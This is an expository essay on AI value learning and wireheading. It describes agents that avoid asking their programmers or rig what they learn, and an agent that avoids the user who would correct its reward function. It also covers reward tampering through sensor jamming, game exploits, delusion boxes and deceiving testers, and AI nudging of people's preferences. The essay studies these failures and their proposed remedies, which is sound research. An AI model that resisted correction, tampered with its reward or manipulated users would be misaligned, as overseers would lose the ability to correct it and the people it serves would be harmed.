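Designers may want an AI to start out uncertain about what is worth doing and to learn this from people, but its present preferences affect how willing it is to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that assigns a 50% chance to each of two things being right to value: baking someone a cake ("Cake") and killing people ("Death"). The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and it will fully accept their answer.

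If the AI does not ask, it will kill, because its present mixture of values makes three deaths worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and one cake worth only 0.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing either answer, and so of making one cake or causing three deaths. Its present mixture values those outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. This is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it prefers not to ask.

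The mistake is to use the values the agent had before learning to judge what it will do afterward. A realistic agent judges its future the same way, so it would rather stop learning. Armstrong's correction is to score each possible future by the values that would be correct in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

The correction is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "Cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant keeps its values at 50–50 and lets it value three deaths at 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead produce three cakes but only one death, it would give up some utility to make someone say "Cake".

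To remove this incentive, Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics". Let *P*(*u*) be the agent's present probability that *u* is the correct utility function. The rule requires that, for every action *a*,

E[*P*(*u*) after *a*] = *P*(*u*).

Asking may move the probability of Cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must not be able to predict which. If it already knows the answer will be "Cake", it must value cake now, so it gains nothing by not asking.

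Even under this rule, an agent can prefer to avoid information about which option is moral. Suppose either cakes or deaths will turn out to be easy, with equal chances, and the agent expects a reliable source to say "the moral option is the hard one". Hearing this would not change its overall odds between Cake and Death, but it would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including that cakes are easy. He admits that it is unclear how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

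His alternative is to pay the agent exactly enough to make it indifferent to the change. When it moves from utility function *u* to *v*, its new score becomes

*v* − E(*v* if the change happens) + E(*u* if the change is blocked).

For the paperclip maximiser, this is the number of staples, minus 1,000, plus 100. The maximiser expects a score of 100 whether or not it switches, so it has no reason to seek or prevent the switch. After the switch, the two corrections are constants, so it can raise its score only by making more staples. Armstrong sends the signal to switch through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal, which gives "if the change is blocked" a definite meaning.

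Before the switch, however, an indifferent agent would melt down all of tomorrow's staple wire to make one extra paperclip today, because the formula cancels any loss to its future goal. Armstrong notes that the agent may also have no motive to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and that it could build other agents without that mechanism. It also has no desire to learn about values, although designers could add one if they gave up exact indifference. And since the agent would accept staples as readily as human welfare as its new goal, the designers still have to choose that goal.

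### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when a learning process lets an agent steer what it learns. In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for being a doctor if that is the goal, so it would prefer the answer "banker".

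They describe a learning process by the probability *P*(*R* | *h*) that it gives to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments μ in advance, so that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | η, μ) × *P*(μ | *h*),

with the sum taken over all possible environments. The agent's actions can then change what it knows about its environment, but they cannot change which reward function is right there. The weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, which means that the reward function the agent expects to end up with, on average, is the same whatever it does. Whether the child's questions meet these conditions depends on the parents:

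- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child cannot shift the average and the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career, so the process is still influenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it picks its career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

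A child in a riggable process will even give up points to get the answer it wants. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under either goal, it still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of the 1 it would get after asking the father.

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black. The agent normally gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this goal and get a point if its own side loses. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

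Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem in simulation, on a grid with money one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step cost 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, it gave both careers equal weight. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. This scored 4.9 under its equal weighting, but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

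The remedy they tested makes the right answer depend on what would have happened under a fixed policy. In their example, designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope in an hour, which lets the agent write the note itself. If the designers instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, forging the note doesn't help. In the grid, the fixed policy was to ask the mother, and the agent using the remedy went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

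This shows that designers can remove an incentive to steer the learning, but the child's goal is still only as good as the mother's advice. The paper also proves that, given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour. This is true even of the process that makes the chess agent lose on purpose. So an uninfluenceable process can still teach the wrong thing if η links environments to rewards in a strange way. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle η carefully in advance and give up much of their ability to correct it later.

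### Satisficers and language models

Some agents may have no lasting goal to preserve, or may approve of changes that a maximiser would reject. A satisficer, for example, may approve of building a maximiser. Armstrong argued in the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its target may be to rewrite itself as a maximiser.

A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and so expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

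Other commenters objected that the result depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally's utility function stops rising at 9 paperclips, then 10 are worth no more to her than 9, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. She could also avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and planning to refuse the first offer, but she would then be acting like a maximiser. In the original example, Sally satisfies the endorsement criterion when she rewrites herself, because her present preferences rank 9 above 8.5. If designers chose a satisficer for its restraint, her approval of the rewrite does not preserve that restraint.

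*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, take their objectives from each new prompt and do not carry commitments forward. In its example, a user says that vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that there are debates about it, putting pleasantness ahead of accuracy. If this is right, the stability argument barely applies to these models, because the goal used to judge a change may not last from one message to the next. However, the claim is conceptual, and it fits a chatbot answering single messages better than a system that carries a written plan through a long task.

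Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They worried about models that behave well only because they never examine their highest-level goals. Long tasks reward a model for reconsidering failing plans, and if it learns this as a general habit, it might eventually reconsider the goals that keep it safe.

One of their experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. The researchers drew sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked each model which card it preferred in every pair. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers one card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone could exploit such a cycle by charging the model a little for each swap until it was back where it started. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo.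 When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, across six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

Lucassen and colleagues interpret the smaller number of cycles in two ways. More capable models may be approaching consistent preferences that still allow people to correct the models, or they may be losing the inconsistencies that made them correctable. Stated preferences about cards in a game can't show which interpretation is right, and they are weak evidence of how a model would treat its deeper aims.

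The experiment does illustrate that making preferences consistent leaves open which ones to keep. Suppose a model prefers Village to Smithy, Smithy to Market, and Market to Village. It can break the cycle by dropping any one of these preferences, and its choice determines which card ranks first. In Dominion, the aim of winning gives the model a reason to choose one ranking over the others. If the three items were final goals instead of cards, the model would have no further aim to guide its choice, and any of the three rankings would be free of cycles.

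## Does requiring present endorsement prevent wireheading?

The 2016 theorems about self-modifying agents do not rule out wireheading, which means raising a measure of success directly, without achieving what it stands for. A chess program that keeps its goal can still tamper with the board software to make it report false wins. The term wireheading refers to a wire in the brain. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre. The rats soon pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

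An AI can wirehead by corrupting its own reward or evidence, or by altering people so that they report satisfaction. Suppose the tenant's assistant earns a monthly reward equal to the score she gives it in a survey. It could break into the survey software and enter a 10 every month, or it could change the tenant's preferences so that she gives it a 10 herself. The endorsement criterion treats these differently because faking the survey need not change anyone's preferences.

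### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents are idealised: each one considers every environment that a computer program could describe and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They added a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step:

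1. The agent chooses something to do in the world and also writes a program for the box.
2. The world produces an observation.
3. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent.

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't start out knowing about the box, but it can discover it by exploring. Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as possible. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time.
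- A goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show those observations.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box only shows it what it wrote itself, which tells it nothing about the world outside, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

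How soon an agent turns to the box depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability and *r* the average reward that the reinforcement-learning agent expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, since it pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. The goal-seeking agent can need far less certainty, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

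The endorsement criterion does not stop any of this, because it covers only changes to preferences, and using the box changes none. Even if designers extended it to cover every action, the first three agents would still endorse using the box, because their present preferences are about rewards, observations or correct predictions, and the box supplies all of these.

A deluded agent may also be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argued that, in a simplified case, the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once the box supplies full reward, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code.

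### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent may tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent may instead tamper with the reward function's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS fault to make it seem that it had reached its destination.

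The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for the first kind in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t* and Θₜ the reward function in force then. A standard agent, like the hedonistic agent that switched to staples, maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ). Schmidhuber's agent, choosing at time *k*, maximises

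Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ),

which scores every future state with the reward function it has now.

Such an agent may anticipate how a change of reward function would affect its later actions, as the realistic agent does, or ignore this and plan as if it would always follow its current reward function, as the ignorant agent does.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

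| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |
| Learns what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

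The anticipating agent counts the rocks it would stop collecting as a loss, so the correction fails the endorsement criterion if the agent applies it to itself. The agent that ignores changes gets the diamonds only because it does not protect its current preference. If the user is the judge, the correction passes, since the user wants diamonds. The criterion can therefore stop an agent from giving itself unearned rewards, but whether it also blocks corrections depends on who must endorse the change. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

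These results need much the same assumptions as the 2016 theorems, and those assumptions can fail. An agent could gain by changing its reward function if the change convinced others it was inclined to cooperate. An agent that anticipates changes might also alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Scoring the future with the current reward function does not stop an agent from corrupting that function's inputs. Ring and Orseau noted that Schmidhuber's agents would still use the delusion box. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Its current reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area, so it gives a high score to covering the lens with pictures and then looking at the goal area.

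Hibbard addressed this by having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping pictures to the lens still believes the real diamond is across the grid, so the pictures don't increase its reward. The post *clarifying wireheading terminology* describes the fault this corrects, in which the AI counts interference with the process that produces its reward as a real gain.

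However, the reward function then has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent records 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), but after more training records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that expects the old format would encourage the opposite behaviour. The beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, a much simpler failure than wireheading.

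### Learning from rewards without trusting all of them

Designers often can't write down the right reward function, so they may want the agent to learn it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function, instead of maximising the reward itself.

Requiring present endorsement is not enough by itself to prevent wireheading. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent can either keep the game level or lose it. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a function that scores a loss at +1. Both functions score a level game at 0. The agent can also jam its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. If it loses with a jammed sensor, the reading of 1 appears to prove that losing is good, so the agent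 expects a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without some further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does.

Their remedy compares two predictions. Let *B*(*r* | *s*) be the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* in state *s*, taking into account anything it has done to its sensor. Let *C*(*r* | *s*) be the probability that the true utility function gives that state the score *r*. An action is "consistency preserving" if, for every state *s* that it might lead to and every reward *r*,

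*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*).

The agent may take an action only if its prediction of the score it will observe matches its prediction of the right score. For a lost game with a working sensor, the agent assigns −1 a probability of 2/3 and +1 a probability of 1/3 in both predictions. With a jammed sensor, it is certain to observe +1 but still assigns only a 1/3 probability to +1 being the right score, so the rule forbids jamming the sensor and losing.

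| Action | Permitted? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, sensor working | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor working | Yes | (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | No | 1 |

The main theorem says that, for permitted actions, the value of an action *a* reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*),

summed over states *s* and utility functions *u*. The observed reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. It can still learn from rewards, because the rule enforces a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. A designer can apply it without listing every way of tampering with a sensor.

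Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state that displayed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the agent constrained by their rule could choose only states with an undistorted reward.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not show what happens over a long sequence of choices. It does not rule out accidental delusion or tampering by someone else. The designer also has to make *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

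Everitt and Hutter identify a deeper gap in an appendix. One of the utility functions the agent considers possible may assign value to the sensor reading itself. This function fits every reward the agent will ever see, whether or not the sensor is working properly, and it ranks a jammed sensor above a working one. If the agent gives this function enough weight, it will favor tampering by its present values. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function's starting probability may be too small to matter. If it isn't, the designers have to decide that valuing the reading is a mistake, and they can't learn this from what the agent endorses.

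### Experience machines and drugs

An AI can also alter the people whose satisfaction it measures while leaving every sensor intact. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotional states to generate more "likes". In such cases the AI changes the person who judges the outcome, so the test of present endorsement depends on the preferences that person had before the change.

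In the classic example, from *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You might feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Inside, you would not know you were in the machine.

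Nozick expected people to refuse to enter the machine. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And the machine would cut us off from any reality deeper than what people can make.

Suppose the tenant agrees with him. She now gives life in the machine 2 points and her ordinary life 6, but once inside she would give the machine 10. The criterion uses only her present ratings, so it forbids the AI to plug her in, as it should. But it would permit the AI to do so if she gave the machine 8 beforehand.

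Her answer may also depend on whether she is already in such a machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were in one and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. Only 13% did among those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and about half did among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the usual refusal to enter the machine partly to a preference for the status quo. The groups were small and the choice was imaginary, but the results suggest that an AI could get a different answer by asking after the change instead of before it.

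Addiction makes the timing more important. Suppose that before her first dose, the tenant gives a life on heroin 1 point and a life without it 8. The criterion then forbids an AI from getting her addicted. Once she is addicted, she may give a life on heroin 8 and a life without it 3. If the AI first consults her then, the criterion lets it offer her a stronger drug that deepens the craving. It also forbids a treatment that would remove the craving, because that would lead to a life she now ranks lower.

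Some people would say that nothing has gone wrong if she really wants the drug. Armstrong (2019) argued in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to some goal. In the comments, Gordon Seidoh Worley applied this to heroin. He wrote that addicts often know they are choosing a good feeling at the expense of other things, and that to them this feels like getting what they want. In his view, it looks like wireheading only to an outsider who thinks they have the wrong values. On this view, someone who freely enters the experience machine has simply satisfied her preference.

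Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts do not want the drug at every moment. He said he was addicted to much more minor things, such as the news, and had done things even though he knew before, during and after that he didn't want to do them. An AI that infers preferences from behaviour could misread such a person, who may keep taking a drug without ever endorsing it. If the tenant's settled ranking puts a life without heroin first, the criterion permits the treatment after all.

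That reply does not apply to someone who wants the drug wholeheartedly, or who calmly chooses the machine after years of thought. Nozick offered a stronger reply in 1989. He wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. He denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give us something we desire, since that would make getting whatever we desire the standard. He objected to spending a whole life in the machine, but not to plugging in for a while, which might teach a person something or give acceptable pleasures in limited doses.

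If Nozick is right, a person can freely choose an experience machine and still lose something important. But this is a claim about what is good for people, and someone who wants only pleasant experiences has no reason by her own standards to accept it. The claim isn't part of the endorsement criterion either, so unless designers add a separate prohibition, the criterion protects people only from experience machines they don't want.

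### What the barometers were for

The disagreement about the willing addict is partly about what to count as wireheading. Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* tests the word on an AI whose task is to increase air pressure and which gets a reward for doing so. He considers several things it might do:

- rewrite its internal reward counter
- change the input to the wire that feeds the counter
- threaten the people who decide what signal to send
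- set all the world's barometers to show high pressure
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide

Armstrong calls all of these wireheading except the last, because filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but would really raise the air pressure. He concludes that an agent wireheads when it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the intended goal, so that the channel no longer measures that goal. A barometer is a narrow channel because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere.

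The domes show that "narrow" has no sharp boundary. If they grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, and the AI pumps in air, it has raised the pressure everywhere and is no longer wireheading. For domes of intermediate size, it is unclear whether the AI is wireheading. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the unclear cases might never arise. That may be true, but classifying even the small domes requires knowing the goal. If the owners wanted to find out whether their barometers work at high pressure, small domes would be a sensible way to do it.

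Armstrong made the same point with an example in which a tester presses a button when an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether he presses it. If the AI tricks him into pressing it, this looks like wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's owners want him to press the button so that he will leave. Then the same software, behaving the same way, is doing what its owners want. Armstrong concluded that an account of wireheading needs at least a partial specification of what people value, and he suspected the same of several other safety problems.

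Armstrong was less certain about CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The designers wanted it to race, so the score was a poor measure of their goal. He still thought this was probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is much of the game. He would be more willing to call a similar trick wireheading in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect building and running a whole city.

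The tenant's survey has the same ambiguity. Suppose the assistant's soothing remarks lead her to answer 10 while she stays in the small flat. If the survey was meant to find out whether she had the home she wanted, the assistant has corrupted the measurement. If she had hired the assistant to help her feel at ease wherever she lived, it has done its job. The score is 10 either way, so the assistant can't use it to tell which preference to put in the place of *p*.

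## Can preferences degenerate through steps that are each endorsed?

The endorsement criterion judges one change at a time, but an AI that works with someone for years may bring about hundreds of changes. Each could pass even if the person would never have agreed to the end result. Preference degeneration is a gradual shift towards preferences that are simpler or easier to satisfy, and that the starting agents would reject. Stepwise endorsement is especially vulnerable to it because the earlier changes alter the preferences the person uses to judge the later ones.

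### Gandhi's smaller pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander returns to the Gandhi who refuses a pill that would make him a murderer. In Alexander's version, Gandhi refuses the pill even for $1 million, but accepts the same sum for a weaker pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. Alexander then repeats the offer.

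Suppose the original Gandhi, thinking it over calmly, would take five pills and stop, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be certain of remaining a pacifist. But a man with 95% of his pacifism decides whether to take the sixth, and that man is less troubled than the original by the prospect of falling to 90%. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills, approving of each one, until he is killing people.

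Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but Alexander finds this odd, since Gandhi would be giving up a million dollars to avoid a change that might never show in his behaviour. Alexander instead suggests a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary line that a person commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to stop after five pills, or leave the things he treasures most with a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would then collect $5 million and remain 95% Gandhi. He needs some way to enforce the limit, because 95%-Gandhi would want his own fence at 90%.

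A slide like this can happen without pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same is true at 12:10 and at 12:20, so he keeps playing until sunrise.

A group's preferences can degenerate even if none of its members changes their mind. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each followed by 1% of the population, and an atheist 49% who hate religion. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they go along with a ban on Taoism, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The remaining religions now make up 48% of the country, so the atheists can outvote them and ban Zoroastrianism too. A rule that requires the current majority to endorse each step would allow all of these bans, because each one removes some of the people who would have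 opposed the next.

### Three gains that add up to a loss

The same thing can happen with much milder changes. Suppose an AI chooses books for a reader called Clara, who gives depth a weight *w* and pleasure a weight 1 − *w*. The AI suggests lighter books three times. Each switch gives her 1 unit less depth, and the three switches give her 2, 1.1 and 0.8 units more pleasure. As she gets used to lighter books, *w* falls from 0.6 at the first decision to 0.5 at the second and 0.4 at the third.

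| Switch | Weight on depth at the time | Gain by that weight | Gain by the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.05 | −0.6 + 0.4 × 1.1 = −0.16 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.28 |

Each of Clara's three switches counts as a gain by the weight she holds when she makes it, so the stepwise rule allows them all. By her first weight, however, they add up to 0.20 − 0.16 − 0.28 = −0.24, so she would have been better off keeping her old books.

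If Clara knows that accepting the first switch will lead to the other two, she is choosing between −0.24 and 0, and she refuses. A test that covers only one step compares 0.20 with 0 and allows the switch. The result of applying the condition *p*(X) ≥ *p*(Y) therefore depends on whether X covers only the next few books or everything that follows from choosing them.

If Clara also has foresight later on, she can safely accept the first switch and keep the gain of 0.20. At the second decision, with a weight of 0.5, she would see that the second switch leads to the third. Across the two, she would lose 2 units of depth and gain 1.9 units of pleasure, which is worth −1 + 0.95 = −0.05 to her, so she would refuse the second switch. But she has to predict what the AI will offer later and how each book will change her, and an AI that wanted her to accept would have no reason to tell her.

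A series of approved steps can also go wrong because the test used to approve them is noisy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that repeatedly generate changes to themselves and adopt the one that scores best on a test. In one simplified case, every candidate change makes the system worse by the same amount, |μ|, but luck makes some look like improvements. If the system draws new test questions each round and adopts a change with probability *p*, its real performance falls by |μ|*p* per round on average, even though every adopted change showed a gain on the test. For example, if each change causes a true loss of 0.5 points and the chance of adopting one is 40%, the system loses an average of 0.2 points per round. Trying more candidates makes the problem worse, and using more test questions reduces it.

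Here the standard never changes, so going back to the original would not help, because anyone who applied it with the same noisy test would have approved the same changes.

### Whether improvements can run in a circle

If preferences adapt to whatever a person has, a series of improvements might even take her back to where she began. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) works out when this can happen. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. When those preferences depend on the economy, von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

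Let ρ(*x*) be the preferences a person settles into after living with a bundle of goods *x*. Von Weizsäcker calls a person's preferences adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* under ρ(*x*), she also prefers *y* to *x* under ρ(*y*). For example, if someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after settling there. In an improving sequence of bundles, she prefers each bundle to the previous one under the preferences the previous one gave her, which is a form of stepwise endorsement.

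Adaptive preferences alone do not rule out a circle. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three bundles, which we can replace with cities:

| Where she lives | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris, Berlin, Rome |
| Paris | Rome, Paris, Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin, Rome, Paris |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and she approves of every move and never regrets her last one. But she goes from Berlin to Paris to Rome and back to Berlin.

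His first theorem gives conditions under which no improving sequence returns to its start. Her preferences must be adaptive. They must also be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the goods or in her tastes do not reverse a strict preference. She must always want more of everything. A regularity condition limits how her indifference curves, the lines joining bundles she likes equally, can cross when her tastes change. With more than two goods, he also assumes that whenever she can improve from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, she could instead have gone by way of some mixture of *x* and *z*. The theorem does not apply to the three cities because there are no options in between them.

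An extra assumption makes the reason easier to see. Suppose we could measure her satisfaction on one scale before and after her tastes change, and that she gets the most out of any bundle once she is used to it. Moving to a bundle she prefers raises her satisfaction, and getting used to it cannot lower it. Her satisfaction is therefore higher after every move, so she can never return to the bundle and tastes she started with.

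His second theorem goes in the other direction. If no improving sequence is circular, and if what a person ends up buying on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes, then her preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed function *V* such that *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when some improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker 2014) states the overall result more briefly: improvement sequences are acyclic if and only if preferences are adaptive. The example of the cities shows why the longer version needs its other conditions.

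### What a sequence without circles can still do

A path that never returns to its start may still lead somewhere bad. Clara's preferences are adaptive, provided her weight on depth doesn't recover after the third switch. She prefers each new set of books to the previous one, and prefers it more strongly once she is used to it. Yet she ends up 0.24 worse off as measured by her original weight on depth. A function like *V* would have to rank her last books above her first ones, because an improving sequence leads from one to the other. It would show which way her tastes can move with her approval, but her first self would disagree that this was progress.

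Von Weizsäcker deals with this conflict by assuming that people who can either stand still or follow an improving sequence will choose the sequence, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. He calls this the Improvement Axiom. He considers it a weak assumption, and for ordinary rises in income it probably is. But Clara would reject her sequence if she foresaw its end and expected to spend most of her life there, so the axiom excludes the case that matters for preference degeneration.

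People can also stop improving too early. Von Weizsäcker describes a person who has settled on one affordable bundle even though a series of improvements would lead to a better one. She would first have to spend more than her budget allows to get there, and every small change she can afford looks worse. He suggests that the British, German and Swiss health systems may be stuck in the same way. People in each country strongly prefer their own system, and he guesses that two of the three countries could improve by switching but that none will.

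An outsider can profit from this. If a person's starting tastes determine where she will settle, an advertiser can push her just far enough that she drifts to the worse bundle on her own. Von Weizsäcker proposes treating advertising as illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior resting point that they would otherwise have left, as cigarette advertising might. An AI could likewise steer a person to a worse bundle with one small nudge, after which she would sincerely approve of every further step.

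### Anchored and stepwise endorsement compared

Anchored endorsement would stop Clara after the first switch, because the second is worth −0.16 when judged by her first weight. It would also stop Gandhi at 95%. In both cases the starting agent gets the benefit of the early changes and avoids the later ones.

But the same rule can block moral progress. Suppose the founders of a country give a weight of 0.6 to the privileges of slaveholders and 0.4 to the freedom of slaves. Each of three reforms removes 1 unit of privilege, and they add 2, 1.1 and 0.8 units of freedom. Each reform makes the next generation care less about privilege, so its weight falls to 0.5 and then 0.4. Stepwise endorsement allows all three reforms, while anchored endorsement stops after the first because the founders would reject the second. These are the same numbers as in Clara's case, so a rule based only on them must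 treat the end of slavery the same way as the loss of her taste for serious books.

The main drawback of anchoring is lock-in, which means fixing preferences so that later agents cannot revise them, even for good reasons. Dai's frozen utility function has this drawback, and so would an AI that kept optimising for whatever reward function a person started with. Stepwise endorsement lets later generations correct the founders' preferences, but it just as readily lets preferences get worse.

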